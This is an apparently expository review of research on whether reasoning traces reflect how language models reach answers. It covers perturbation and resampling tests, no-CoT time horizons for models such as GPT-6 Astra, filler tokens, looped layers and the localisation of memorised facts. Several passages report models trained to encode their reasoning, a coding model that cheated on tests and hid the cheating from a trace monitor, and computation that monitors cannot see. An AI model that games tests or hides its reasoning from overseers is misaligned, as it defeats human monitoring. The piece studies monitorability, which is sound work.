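In one question, 30% of a population owned a television and 24% of those people owned at least four. The planted mistake changed 24% to 20%. The model continued from there, got 6%, and chose 4.67% because 6% wasn't an option. The correct answer, 7.2%, was an option and was slightly closer to 6%.

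The table gives results for five of the eight sets. The middle columns show the approximate share of answers that changed, averaged over the positions of the cut or mistake.

| Question set | Trace cut short | Mistake planted | Accuracy gained from the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 15.3 points |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 3.8 |
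| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | −4.7 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.8 |

On LogiQA, the traces changed many answers, but they made nearly as many wrong as they corrected. The gain in accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how much a trace affects the answers.

Planted mistakes changed more answers than cuts did on all eight sets. Some of the difference may be chance, because the model wrote a new ending at random after each mistake. But a planted mistake also gives the model something false to follow, whereas after a cut it can still use any other information it has.

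Rewording the trace hardly affected accuracy, and replacing it with dots brought no improvement over answering directly. The benefit of this model's traces therefore didn't come from a code hidden in the wording, or merely from the extra forward passes. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't check their tests against the model's real reasoning, because they had no independent way to see it.

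### When another route takes over

Suppose a model gets 800 of 1,000 questions right, and reads the answer from its trace every time. Researchers then remove the traces. The model computes the answers internally instead and gets 720 right. The researchers might conclude that the model had used its trace for only 80 of the 800 right answers, when it had used the trace for all of them.

Let u be the share of right answers that the model reads from its trace, and b the share of those that another route would also get right. Removing the trace then loses a share

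d = u(1 − b)

of the right answers. In the example, u = 1 and b = 0.9, so d = 0.1. A model that used its trace for only a tenth of its right answers, and had no backup for them (u = 0.1, b = 0), would lose exactly as much. The loss is therefore only a minimum for u. Even that assumes that removing the trace does no other damage, and a model trained always to write a trace might do badly without one simply because the format is unfamiliar.

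Planting a false trace can have the opposite problem and overstate how much the model uses its written reasoning. Imagine a second model that normally computes every answer internally and ignores what it has written. Given a trace ending in "so the total is 292", it answers 292, because its final answers in training always matched the written conclusion. An experimenter can change every answer this way, even though u is zero. The conflict between the trace and the internal computation has activated a route that played no part in the normal run, much as removing an attention head can activate a backup head. A planted trace may also contain something that the model's own trace lacked, such as a plainly stated answer.

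If the first model had a perfect backup, these tests couldn't distinguish the two models, because both would keep all their right answers when the trace was removed and both would follow a false trace. Some of the models that Cox and colleagues tested came close to this pattern. They usually kept their answers without the trace but often followed a false one.

Different tests can also give different results for the same traces. In Zaman and Srivastava's study, erasing steps from the model's weights usually changed more answers than replacing the trace with dots for two Llama models, but fewer for a Gemma model.

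### Scoring one step at a time

The steps in a trace can also back each other up. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, try to allow for this. They make small random changes to the numbers in a step, then force the model to answer immediately after it. They do this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed as well. If P is the probability that the model gives its original answer, then

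necessity = P(step intact, earlier steps intact) − P(step changed, earlier steps intact)

sufficiency = P(step intact, earlier steps changed) − P(step changed, earlier steps changed)

True-Thinking Score = (|necessity| + |sufficiency|) / 2

Suppose the earlier steps already lead to 282 and the step under test confirms it. The four probabilities, in the order above, might be 0.98, 0.96, 0.80 and 0.20. Necessity is only 0.02, because the earlier steps still lead to 282 when this one is altered. But sufficiency is 0.60, so the step scores 0.31 and doesn't look useless.

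Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if it scores 0.005 or less. On MATH, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps were decorative, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Decorative steps often came between high-scoring steps, and some looked like checks of earlier work.

Removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps largely preserved accuracy, while removing high-scoring steps quickly reduced it. After training on traces without the low-scoring half, a smaller Nemotron model was as accurate on MATH as before and wrote a third fewer tokens (488 instead of 732). The abstract gives a 66% reduction, apparently by mistake.

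The scores probably exaggerate how much of a trace is decorative. A good plan can score close to zero because the model is forced to answer before the plan can affect what it writes next. That would also explain why later steps scored higher on average. And if the model can work out the answer from the question alone, all four probabilities may be close to 1, so all the steps look decorative even if the model normally relies on them.

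### Letting the model continue

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, let the model finish its reasoning instead of forcing an answer. For each sentence in a trace, they generated 100 continuations that kept the sentence and 100 in which the model wrote a new one in its place. They discarded replacements with nearly the same meaning and compared the final answers:

importance = D_KL[p(answer | different sentence) ‖ p(answer | original sentence)]

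D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, and is zero if they are identical.

Sampling several continuations from the same point avoids the main problem with planted traces, because the model writes all the text itself. It also gives clearer evidence about whether the answer was already fixed at that point. The question and the text so far are the same in every continuation, so the network's activity up to that point is the same too. If the continuations lead to different answers, the difference must come from something the model wrote afterwards.

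The study covered 20 reasoning traces from a distilled 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, on 10 problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. Calculations looked most important when the model was forced to answer, but sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt mattered more when it could continue reasoning.

In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first reasoned that each of the five base-16 digits needs four binary digits, for a total of 20. In sentence 13, it decided to convert the number to decimal and then to binary, which eventually gave the right answer, 19. Continuations that included this sentence were far more likely to end correctly. Forcing the model to answer right after the sentence did not reveal its importance, because the model still had to do the conversion.

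Bogdan and colleagues also estimated each sentence's direct effect on later ones by blocking all attention to it and measuring the change in each later sentence. These estimates correlated only modestly with the resampling results (0.20 on average). Some disagreement is to be expected, because resampling also includes effects that pass through the sentences in between.

Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that backup routes remain a problem. If the model doesn't think of converting to decimal in sentence 13, it may do so in sentence 20, and sentence 13 will then look unimportant. *Thought Branches* (2025) reports that reasoning models often bring back an idea after researchers remove it, so it compares the original trace with traces in which the idea never appears. This measures the effect of having the idea at all, rather than the effect of having it at that point, which the simpler comparison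 measures.

### Two similar sentences

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, borrow a measure from reinforcement learning. The value V(s) of an unfinished trace s is the chance that the model will reach a particular answer if it continues from there. Q(s, a) is the same chance after it adds step a. The importance of the step is its advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

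The target can be the correct answer or the model's original answer. Du and colleagues mostly use the original answer because they want to explain what the model did. Unlike the Kullback–Leibler divergence, advantage also shows whether a step moved the model towards or away from the target.

In one trace on a geometry problem, the model twice checked for a mistake, using similar sentences. At step 220, it wrote that it might have set up the problem wrongly, and its chance of reaching its final answer, which was correct, didn't change. At step 305, it wrote that it might have the wrong coordinates for one point. This check uncovered a sign error, and the chance rose from about 52% to about 94%, an advantage of 0.42.

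Du and colleagues estimated each value from 50 continuations. An estimate near 50% then has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, and the difference between two such estimates has a standard error of about 10. Comparing neighbouring steps would therefore produce many false alarms in a trace with hundreds of steps, so they looked for lasting shifts. They called a step consequential if there was at least a 95% probability that it had changed the value by more than 10 points.

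They applied this to small Qwen3 models on six sets of mathematics problems. In the smallest model, which has 1.7 billion parameters, only about 2% of steps were consequential. Almost every response to the hard AIME competition problems had at least one consequential step, but such steps were less common in responses to easier questions.

Du and colleagues also tracked the chance of a correct answer through each response. For the smallest model, this chance was above 50% from the first step onwards in 24% of responses. Turning on thinking mode, which made the model write a much longer trace, raised this share to 61%. The share also rose with model size, from 25% for the smallest model to 39% for one with 8 billion parameters. Du and colleagues conclude that thinking mode and size help mainly because more problems are "effectively solved before the response begins".

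A high value at the start means the model will probably reach the right answer after writing its trace, not that it already has the answer. A model that can reliably multiply long numbers by writing out the steps has a value close to 1 from the beginning, so each step has an advantage close to zero, yet it would fail without the trace. Du and colleagues make a similar point about logical expressions, where a necessary step can have no advantage because the model was always going to write it. The 61% may also be too high, because they left out the longest thinking-mode traces, which probably came from harder problems.

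In another test, the smallest model responded to 100 ethical dilemmas with thinking mode on. Without a hint, 58% of responses contained a consequential step. When the prompt suggested an answer, only 15% did, and the model gave the suggested answer 95% of the time. The hint apparently made the outcome so likely that nothing in the trace could change it much.

### Can a reader tell which steps mattered?

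People often ask a language model to judge which parts of a trace were important. Du and colleagues tested this by asking four Qwen models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, to rate the steps written by the smallest model. They also trained versions of all four models for this task.

They scored how well each judge ranked the consequential steps above the others. A random ranking would score about 0.02. Even a perfect judge wouldn't score 1, because the estimates of importance are noisy. To estimate the highest realistic score, they used half of the continuations to predict the results from the other half.

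The best judge without special training scored about a ninth of the ceiling on problems from the same sets. Training helped a lot on responses that ended in a wrong answer, where the trained judges scored 0.28 to 0.30 against a ceiling of about 0.6. On responses that ended in a right answer, they scored at most 0.10 against a ceiling of at least 0.51. Wrong responses may be easier to judge partly because the consequential step is often the one that states the answer.

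A much stronger judge might do better, although larger trained judges in this study did little better than smaller ones. The task may also be impossible to do perfectly from the text, because even a reader who can follow how a step fits into an argument may not know what this particular model would otherwise have written, and the step's advantage depends on that.

### Testing the tests on known faults

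Researchers can check a test by applying it to a model whose traces have a known fault. Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, trained versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open reasoning model, to have three different faults:

- For post-hoc reasoning, the prompt gave the answer and the model learned to write reasoning for it.
- For encoded reasoning, it learned to replace numbers and key terms with other words from a fixed codebook.
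- For internalised reasoning, it learned to write about an unrelated task. For example, it wrote calendar calculations while answering a question about a string of ones and zeros.

They then removed the traces, reworded them, or replaced them with traces about another task, and measured the probability of the original answer. They expected these patterns:

| Type of trace | Removed | Reworded | Replaced |
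|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | Falls | Little change | Falls |
| Encoded | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| Internalised | Falls | Little change | Little change |
| Post-hoc | Little change | No firm prediction | No firm prediction |

The results broadly matched expectations. As training progressed, removing the written reasoning identified the post-hoc model, rewording it identified the encoded model, and replacing it identified the internalised model. But the signal from rewording weakened later in training on one task, and accuracy was hard to maintain in the encoded and internalised models, which may have distorted some scores.

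The scoring formula also has a weakness. If p is the probability of the answer with the trace and p′ without it, then

necessity = (log p − log p′) / −(log p + log p′)

If p falls from 0.99 to 0.89, necessity is 0.84. If p falls from 0.50 to 0.45, necessity is only 0.07, although both are relative drops of about 10%. A high score may therefore mean only that the model was very confident to begin with.

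It's also uncertain whether the post-hoc model ignored its traces. Liu and colleagues reason that the trace can't have contributed, because the prompt already contained the answer. But if the trace repeated the answer, the model could have copied it from either place. When they removed the trace, the model could still copy the answer from the prompt. The experiment therefore confirms that the test detects a trace the model can do without, but not that it detects one the model doesn't use.

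### Training traces to be informative

If models can learn to write traces that have little to do with their answers, training might also push them the other way. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward traces for being informative about the model's output. For each question x, the model writes n traces z₁ to zₙ, each followed by an output. The reward for trace i is

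rᵢ = (1/|oᵢ|) × [log P(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − log(average of P(oᵢ | x, zₖ) over all n traces)]

where oᵢ is the output that followed it and |oᵢ| is the length of that output in tokens. Suppose a one-token output has a probability of 0.8 after its own trace and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 after three others. The average is 0.3, so the reward is log(0.8/0.3) ≈ 0.98. If the output were equally likely after all four traces, the reward would be zero. The method is a form of trace swapping, so it rewards an indirect effect.

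A model could develop a private code that links its traces to its outputs. Anwar and colleagues discourage this by penalising changes in what the model outputs after a given trace. The trace might also just repeat the output, a risk that *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) raised about an earlier version. When Anwar and colleagues deleted such copies, the traces remained almost as useful to a monitor, meaning another model that reads traces to detect bad behaviour.

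The method was tried on a small coding model that had learned to cheat on its tests and hide the cheating in its reasoning traces. The share of programs that really worked rose from 11.2% to 48.6%. The monitor caught 1.4% of the cheating before and 37.4% of the remaining cheating afterwards, with few extra false alarms. Rewarding longer traces alone raised the detection rate only to 3.9%.

To find out why a model wrote better code after training, one experiment had the versions from before and after training write code from each other's reasoning traces. Most of the improvement came from the new traces, which the old version could already turn into working programs. Changing which version wrote the code from a given trace had little effect. This is good evidence that the trace influenced the code.

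There is weaker evidence that the training makes reasoning more consequential in general. Anwar and colleagues applied Du and colleagues' measure to GPT-OSS-20B on ethical dilemmas. After the training, the share of traces with a consequential passage rose from 15% to 18% without a hint and from 24% to 32% with one, but the uncertainty ranges overlapped. The traces also became about twice as long, and a smaller share of the text was consequential. Even before the training, this model produced more consequential reasoning with a hint than without one. Du and colleagues found much less of it with hints in Qwen3-1.7B, so the effect of a hint may depend on the model.

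On three sets of harmful requests, the monitor became better at predicting from the trace whether the model would respond safely, but the trace's measured influence on the response didn't increase. Anwar and colleagues attribute the improvement to a drop in cases where the trace contained a plan to comply with a request but the response didn't comply.

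## How much can a model compute with no written reasoning?

If researchers remove a model's written reasoning and its answer stays the same, the model had another way to reach it. How often that is possible depends on how much the model can work out without writing. In early 2026 the limit was problems that take a person around three minutes, and by September it was probably several times higher. A correct answer to a problem far beyond the limit must have come from the written reasoning, from recall or from luck, but the model may not have needed written reasoning for a problem well within it.

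### Difficulty in human minutes

The usual measure is the no-chain-of-thought (no-CoT) time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that a model solves 50% of the time without writing any reasoning. *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)* (Greenblatt, 2025) estimated it for easy mathematics problems, using a method METR developed for longer tasks. Greenblatt had a language model estimate how long each problem would take a typical AIME participant.

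*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by Ward, Gould and Woodruff, describes a much broader study that they and their colleagues published in June 2026 as *Think Fast*. They tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks covering mathematics, coding, general knowledge, tool use and safety-related skills such as hiding messages in text. Prompts and limits on the output format kept the models from writing any reasoning before they answered. Many questions required a single-token answer, which the model had to produce in one forward pass.

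The team measured each question's difficulty by the average time a person would take to answer it with a calculator, pencil and paper. They had real timings for some benchmarks and ran small trials for others. For the rest, Claude Opus 4.7 estimated the times after seeing human examples. As a second measure, they gave o3-mini, an older reasoning model, eight attempts at each question and counted the tokens in its shortest successful attempt.

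They then fitted a logistic curve, which gives the chance of success p on a task that takes a person time t:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the time horizon. The exponent b determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

Without written reasoning, GPT-5.5's horizon was about 3 minutes, or about 1,500 o3-mini tokens. Since 2019, this horizon in minutes has doubled every 373 days (95% confidence interval: 167 to 691 days). METR's horizon for software tasks, where models can write out their reasoning, doubled every 182 days, about twice as fast. Ward and colleagues think this is because most of the progress since GPT-4 has come from written reasoning.

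### GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, a follow-up by the same team, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, tested OpenAI's new model on 37 of these benchmarks. The table shows the percentage of correct answers without written reasoning.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 64 | 89 |
| Competition mathematics | 39 | 77 |
| ARC-AGI-1 (finding the rule behind grid patterns) | 28 | 92 |
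| ARC-AGI-2 (a harder version) | 1 | 55 |
| Following a chain of lookups | 63 | 100 |
| Sudoku | 25 | 31 |
| KenKen (arithmetic grid puzzles) | 3 | 15 |

Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 benchmarks, and the average gain was 19.5 percentage points. Some of the gain could come from a new prompt, with instructions for Astra to give its answer as the very first token without planning or checking. The researchers doubt that the prompt made the comparison unfair, and a prompt alone seems unlikely to explain a rise from 1% to 55% on ARC-AGI-2.

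Turning these scores into a time horizon is much harder. Astra scored at least 98% on ten benchmarks, compared with four for GPT-5.5. Finding the task length at which a model succeeds half the time requires tasks long enough for it to start failing, and the suite had too few of them. The curve fitted to the 31 short-answer benchmarks puts Astra's horizon at 2.5 hours, but it is so flat that it also implies a 27% chance of success on tasks that take a person 96 hours, which is hard to believe.

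The researchers therefore added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would score zero on all of them. This lowered the estimate to 18.7 minutes, with a confidence interval of about 8 minutes to 1 hour. They think the horizon is probably between 15 and 40 minutes.

One reader objected that the original curve doesn't predict a score of zero on long tasks. The researchers replied that Astra does badly even on some short puzzles, such as sudoku and KenKen, so a suite with longer tasks would surely include some that it always failed. That seems right, but it doesn't determine how many imaginary benchmarks to add, and the estimate depends heavily on that number. If the shortest imaginary benchmark takes 2 hours, the median estimate is 1.1 hours with one added, 39 minutes with three and 16 minutes with 20. The assumption that Astra would always fail these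 benchmarks is also rather harsh, since even the new curve gives it a 26% chance of success on two-hour tasks.

Leaving out the benchmarks that Astra had nearly mastered gave an estimate of 9.2 minutes, which is probably too low because it excludes the tasks Astra did best on.

### Reading the curve

A horizon of 18.7 minutes doesn't mean that Astra can reliably do 18 minutes of work in its head. The fitted slope is −0.554, meaning that the logarithm of the odds of success falls by 0.554 for each unit of the natural logarithm of task length. In the formula above, b is therefore 0.554:

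p = 1 / (1 + (t/18.7)⁰·⁵⁵⁴)

For an 80% chance of success, (t/18.7)⁰·⁵⁵⁴ has to equal 0.25, so

t = 18.7 × 0.25^(1/0.554) ≈ 18.7 × 0.082 ≈ 1.5 minutes

By this formula, Astra should solve four in five tasks that take a person a minute and a half, and one in five that take almost four hours.

The 80% figure also depends much less on the imaginary benchmarks than the 50% figure does. Removing them lowers the 80% figure from 1.5 minutes to 1 minute but raises the 50% figure from 18.7 minutes to 2.5 hours.

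The horizons alone can't show that Astra is better than GPT-5.5, because GPT-5.5's confidence interval, 0.84 to 62 minutes, contains all of Astra's. The models' scores on the same questions are much stronger evidence. If Astra's estimated horizon is about right, progress has been faster than the earlier trend, which reached 7 minutes in 2028 and about 25 minutes in 2030.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, got a similar result using only mathematics problems. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reported AISI's tests of how easily monitors can catch misbehaving AI agents. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), Astra solved, without written working, problems that would take strong competition students about 40 minutes, while the limit for models tested earlier was about 6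 minutes. AISI had earlier estimated 30 minutes for Astra. The September study put Astra's horizon on competition mathematics at 24 minutes, with an interval of 17 to 41, and this estimate didn't need any imaginary tasks.

Mathematics isn't typical. Astra had a usable separate horizon on 16 benchmarks, ranging from 15 seconds on KenKen to 2.6 hours on monitoring an AI agent for sabotage from its actions alone. A person has to read the record of those actions from start to finish, while a transformer processes all of it in parallel, so a task can take a person hours without requiring a long chain of steps. The overall horizon is therefore a poor guide to whether a model needed its written reasoning for a particular question.

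### Following a chain in one pass

Lookup tasks measure the number of steps more directly. Naming the capital of the state containing Dallas takes two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin.

In 2024, models often failed to answer two-hop questions, which require combining two facts, without written reasoning. In *The Two-Hop Curse*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans trained models on invented facts and asked them questions of this kind. The models could answer when they wrote out their reasoning. Without it, they did no better than chance if the two facts had appeared in separate training documents, but they could succeed if both facts were in the prompt.

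A likely reason is that the model computes the first fact too late. For example, if layers 10 to 15 store facts about Texas but the model only computes "Texas" at layer 18, it has already passed the layers it needs next. Biran and colleagues tested this idea in *Hopping Too Late* (2024) by copying activity from a later layer back into an earlier one and running the model from there. For up to 66% of the questions a model had got wrong, at least one such patch produced the right answer. They tried many patches for each question, so a few of these successes may be luck.

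Astra followed chains of up to ten lookups without a mistake. This is a large improvement, but Astra may not have performed the ten lookups one after another. If a prompt lists links such as "A leads to F" and "F leads to C", a network can combine them in pairs, as with the card instructions, and cover ten hops in four rounds. With the links in the prompt, the model also doesn't have to retrieve anything from its weights, which is the step models failed at in 2024, so a perfect score wouldn't show that it can chain ten remembered facts.

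### Filler tokens

A model may be able to compute more without written reasoning if it has extra tokens, even ones that contain no reasoning, known as filler tokens. Each filler token gives the network another position at which to run all its layers, and later positions can use the results through attention.

Filler tokens let a model do more computation in parallel but not more steps in sequence, because the experimenter chooses them in advance and the model can't write partial results into them. They should therefore help with work that can be split into separate parts, such as trying several approaches to a problem, but not with a long chain in which each step needs the previous one.

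Wei and colleagues (2022) and Lanham and colleagues (2023) found that early models gained nothing from rows of dots in place of written reasoning. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) showed that transformers could learn to use the dots. With them, the models solved two artificial tasks that they couldn't solve when answering directly, but learning to do so took carefully designed training.

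Astra can use filler tokens without being trained for the experiment. The researchers added the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on to the end of each question, and compared Astra's accuracy on these questions with its accuracy on the unaltered ones.

| Filler tokens | Change on competition mathematics (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 10 | +2.1 |
| 50 | +6.5 |
| 100 | +9.5 |
| 500 | +12.4 |
| 1,000 | +11.6 |

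The gain levelled off after about 500 tokens, as expected if the model had no more computation it could do in parallel. On other benchmarks, accuracy improved less or fell. It rose by up to 3.7 points on GPQA Diamond, but ten filler tokens lowered it by 14.2 points on a numerical test of strategic scheming.

These results also make it harder to interpret experiments that replace a trace with dots. Researchers use the dots to remove the written reasoning, but the dots may also let a model like Astra compute more internally. If the answer stays the same, it may have come from computation that the dots made possible and that played no part in the original run.

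### Running the same layers again

Developers can also give a model more depth before each token by running some or all of its layers more than once, as in a looped transformer. Researchers call this recurrent depth.

The machine-learning author Sebastian Raschka explains how a model can reuse its layers with the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open model with 22 layers. After layer 22, the vectors go through the whole stack again, so each token gets 44 layers of processing. The model needs about as much computation as one with 44 separate layers, but it stores only half as many layer weights. ByteDance's Ouro-Thinking 2.6B runs 48 layers four times, for a total of 192.

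A second pass through the layers could help when the model computes a fact too late to use it. If the model works out "Texas" at layer 18, it can look up the capital when it reaches layers 10 to 15 again.

Experiments suggest that looping a model's layers helps it calculate but doesn't help it store more information. According to Raschka, *Beyond Parameters* (2025) found that reusing layers improved performance on multi-step mathematics but barely changed how much information the model memorised. Another 2025 study trained a model with 3.5 billion parameters to work with a variable number of loops. Most of the improvement on HellaSwag, a text-completion test, came from the first eight loops, while performance on grade-school mathematics and coding kept improving with further loops.

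In early September 2026, the technology publication The Information reported that Astra used recurrent depth. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model* (Kahn, 2026), published in Fortune, reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth for part of the model. Pachocki and several colleagues at OpenAI criticised The Information for causing undue alarm. According to Kahn, they said OpenAI had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible.

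OpenAI therefore objected mainly to the claim that the design hides the model's reasoning. Pachocki called the reporting "confused" and replied with the factor-of-two comparison to GPT-4's depth. Raschka thinks Astra very likely uses looping, but points out that OpenAI hasn't officially confirmed it and that a model could reach twice the depth with ordinary layers.

A looped model can still write a full trace, because the loops run before each token and don't replace the text. They let the model compute more between one written token and the next. Looping at most doubles the depth, which seems too small a change to explain all of Astra's improvement, especially as GPT-5.5's depth isn't public. Raschka attributes most of Astra's success to better training methods and data. Several of the safety experts in Kahn's report were less worried about Astra than about other companies adopting looping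 and taking it further.

### Better prediction and hidden computation

Pachocki also said that traces were becoming harder to monitor for reasons that didn't depend on architecture. Two months later, OpenAI published a study of what those reasons might be. One of them is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. If p is always 0.25, perplexity is 4, as if the model were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that developers should publish perplexity and use it to compare their models, because better prediction drives much of the progress in AI.

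OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined base models, which are trained only to predict text, and later stages of training. Models with lower perplexity were better at reasoning without writing it out. Some changes to the architecture also improved this ability, even if architecture isn't the main cause. draganover's *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026) collects further evidence of a strong correlation between a base model's perplexity and what the finished model can do without written reasoning.

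A plausible reason for the link is that people often write down a result without the working. A model can therefore better predict the next token after "47 × 6 =" if it can calculate 282 in one pass. Training for better prediction rewards this hidden computation whether or not the developer wants it.

Next-token prediction rewards memorising a product as much as calculating it. A model with lower perplexity usually knows more facts as well, so a correlation between perplexity and arithmetic accuracy can't show how much of the improvement comes from calculation. Newer base models also tend to differ in size and training data, and these differences might contribute too.

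### What a success without a trace leaves open

Some models write out reasoning that they don't need, but a model that can answer a question in one pass may still use its written reasoning when it produces some. Ward and colleagues acknowledge this. They measured how much reasoning a model could do without revealing it, and don't claim that current models are hiding any.

The measured limit may also be too low, because reasoning models are trained to reason in writing before they answer. The filler results show that even a small change to the prompt can raise Astra's score. On the other hand, six of the 37 benchmarks require longer responses, such as whole computer programs. A model can use the first lines of a program as working memory for the rest, so its success on these tasks doesn't come entirely from hidden computation.

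Even on hard questions that require a written trace, a model that can compute more between two written tokens can leave larger steps out of the trace. According to Raschka, OpenAI's documentation links Astra's reduced monitorability mostly to shorter, less informative traces. The shorter traces could mean that Astra does more of the work internally, but a better model also makes fewer mistakes and so has less to write.

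Some of the successes may come from recall. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmarks include factual questions, and that their main result measures reasoning only imperfectly. GPQA Diamond has been public for years, so part of the rise from 64% to 89% could come from models remembering its questions. Lookup chains and arithmetic problems are safer tests, because researchers can easily generate new ones.

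The gain from filler tokens is some evidence that models calculate answers to the competition problems rather than recall them. A model that had memorised an answer shouldn't need 500 extra tokens to produce it, although the extra positions might help it retrieve something it remembers poorly. Matched questions with new numbers, like those of Lan and colleagues, would be a better test. If Astra's score on them stayed close to its 77% on competition mathematics, recall of particular answers could explain very little of that 77%.

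## Where memorised answers are stored

Researchers can estimate how many answers a model remembers by comparing its scores on old questions with its scores on matched questions that have new numbers, but this doesn't show which answers those are. If recall happened in its own part of the network, an observer could check whether the model used that part for a particular answer. Researchers have found parts of networks that matter for remembering facts and texts. They can't yet use any of these parts to tell reliably whether a particular answer came from memory, partly because models also seem to need some of them for arithmetic.

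### Tracing a fact through the network

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the place where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, retrieves a fact such as the city where the Space Needle stands. Their method, causal tracing, is a kind of activation patching that runs the model three times:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The researchers save its activations.
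2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" before the first layer, so the model usually gets the city wrong.
3. In the restored run, they add the noise again but put back one saved activation, at one token and one layer. The model then continues as normal.

If P is the probability of "Seattle" in each run, then

total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted)

indirect effect = P(restored) − P(corrupted)

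Suppose the noise lowers the probability from 90% to 5%, and restoring one activation raises it to 35%. The total effect is 85 percentage points, and the indirect effect of that activation is 30 points.

Over 1,000 factual statements, the total effect averaged 18.6 points. Restoring the layer 15 activation at the last token of the subject ("Needle") recovered 8.7 points on average. At that token, the MLPs' effect peaked at 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

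A restored activation might help only by identifying the building again. To check this, Meng and colleagues restored activations while holding the MLPs at that token in their corrupted state. Activations from the lowest layers then lost their effect, while those from higher layers kept most of theirs. This suggests that the MLPs in between turn the name into information about the building. Meng and colleagues propose that attention in later layers copies this information to the end of the sentence.

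They then tried to change the fact by editing a single MLP. Their method, ROME, treats one of its weight matrices, W, as a store of keys and values. The key k is the activity that "Space Needle" produces, and the value v is an output that would make the model say "Paris". The edited matrix is

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

Multiplying Ŵ by k gives exactly v. The matrix C describes how keys usually vary, which helps the edit disturb other facts as little as possible. In a test on 10,000 facts, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time.

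### Why an edit can work somewhere else

ROME's success in editing a fact does not show that it changes the weights that store the fact. If ROME worked that way, editing a layer should work best for the facts that causal tracing locates there. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, the correlation between the tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero.

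The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well edits worked, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there may have been little left for tracing to explain. But tracing also added little when Hase and colleagues tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

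The two findings are compatible because tracing shows where the model carries information about a fact in a normal run, while editing shows where a change can override that information. The residual stream is a running total, so a strong enough push towards "Paris" from layer 6 can outweigh the combined push towards "Seattle" from layers 14 to 18. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact, and that some of them happen to do so. Meng and colleagues had made a similar conjecture about the middle layers.

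A successful edit is therefore poor evidence of where the fact was stored before the edit. Tracing is more useful for recognising recall because it examines how the unedited model uses the fact. But it mostly points to middle-layer MLPs, which do many other things, so activity in them doesn't show that an answer was recalled.

### Memorised examples and passages

A memorised test question is closer to a single training example than to a fact, which a model can express in many ways. In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) studied memorised examples in image classifiers. They gave 10% of the training images random wrong labels, which a network can learn only by memorising them.

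First, they reset one layer at a time and retrained it on only the correctly labelled images, leaving the other layers unchanged. For most layers, the network still gave nearly all the wrong labels it had memorised, although the retrained layer had not been trained on the mislabelled images since its reset. The other layers must have contained enough information to reproduce those labels.

They then switched off individual neurons, starting with the most important, until the network's prediction changed. This took 5.1 neurons on average for a mislabelled image and 15.7 for a correctly labelled one. The neurons were scattered over several layers, which were similar for both kinds of image. Memorisation was therefore concentrated in a few neurons, but it could not be identified from the layers they were in.

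In *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) tested whether five localisation methods could find memories whose location they already knew. To create each memory, they chose 0.1% of the neurons in a language model's MLPs at random and trained only the weights leading out of those neurons until the model had memorised a new sentence. They did this for 156 sentences, using a fresh copy of the model each time.

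The most successful method overall learns an on-off switch for each neuron, keeping as few on as possible while the model still recites the sentence. When limited to selecting 0.1% of the neurons, it found 46% to 56% of the right ones, depending on the model. When limited to 0.5%, it found 68% to 94%. Random selection would have found 0.1% and 0.5%, respectively.

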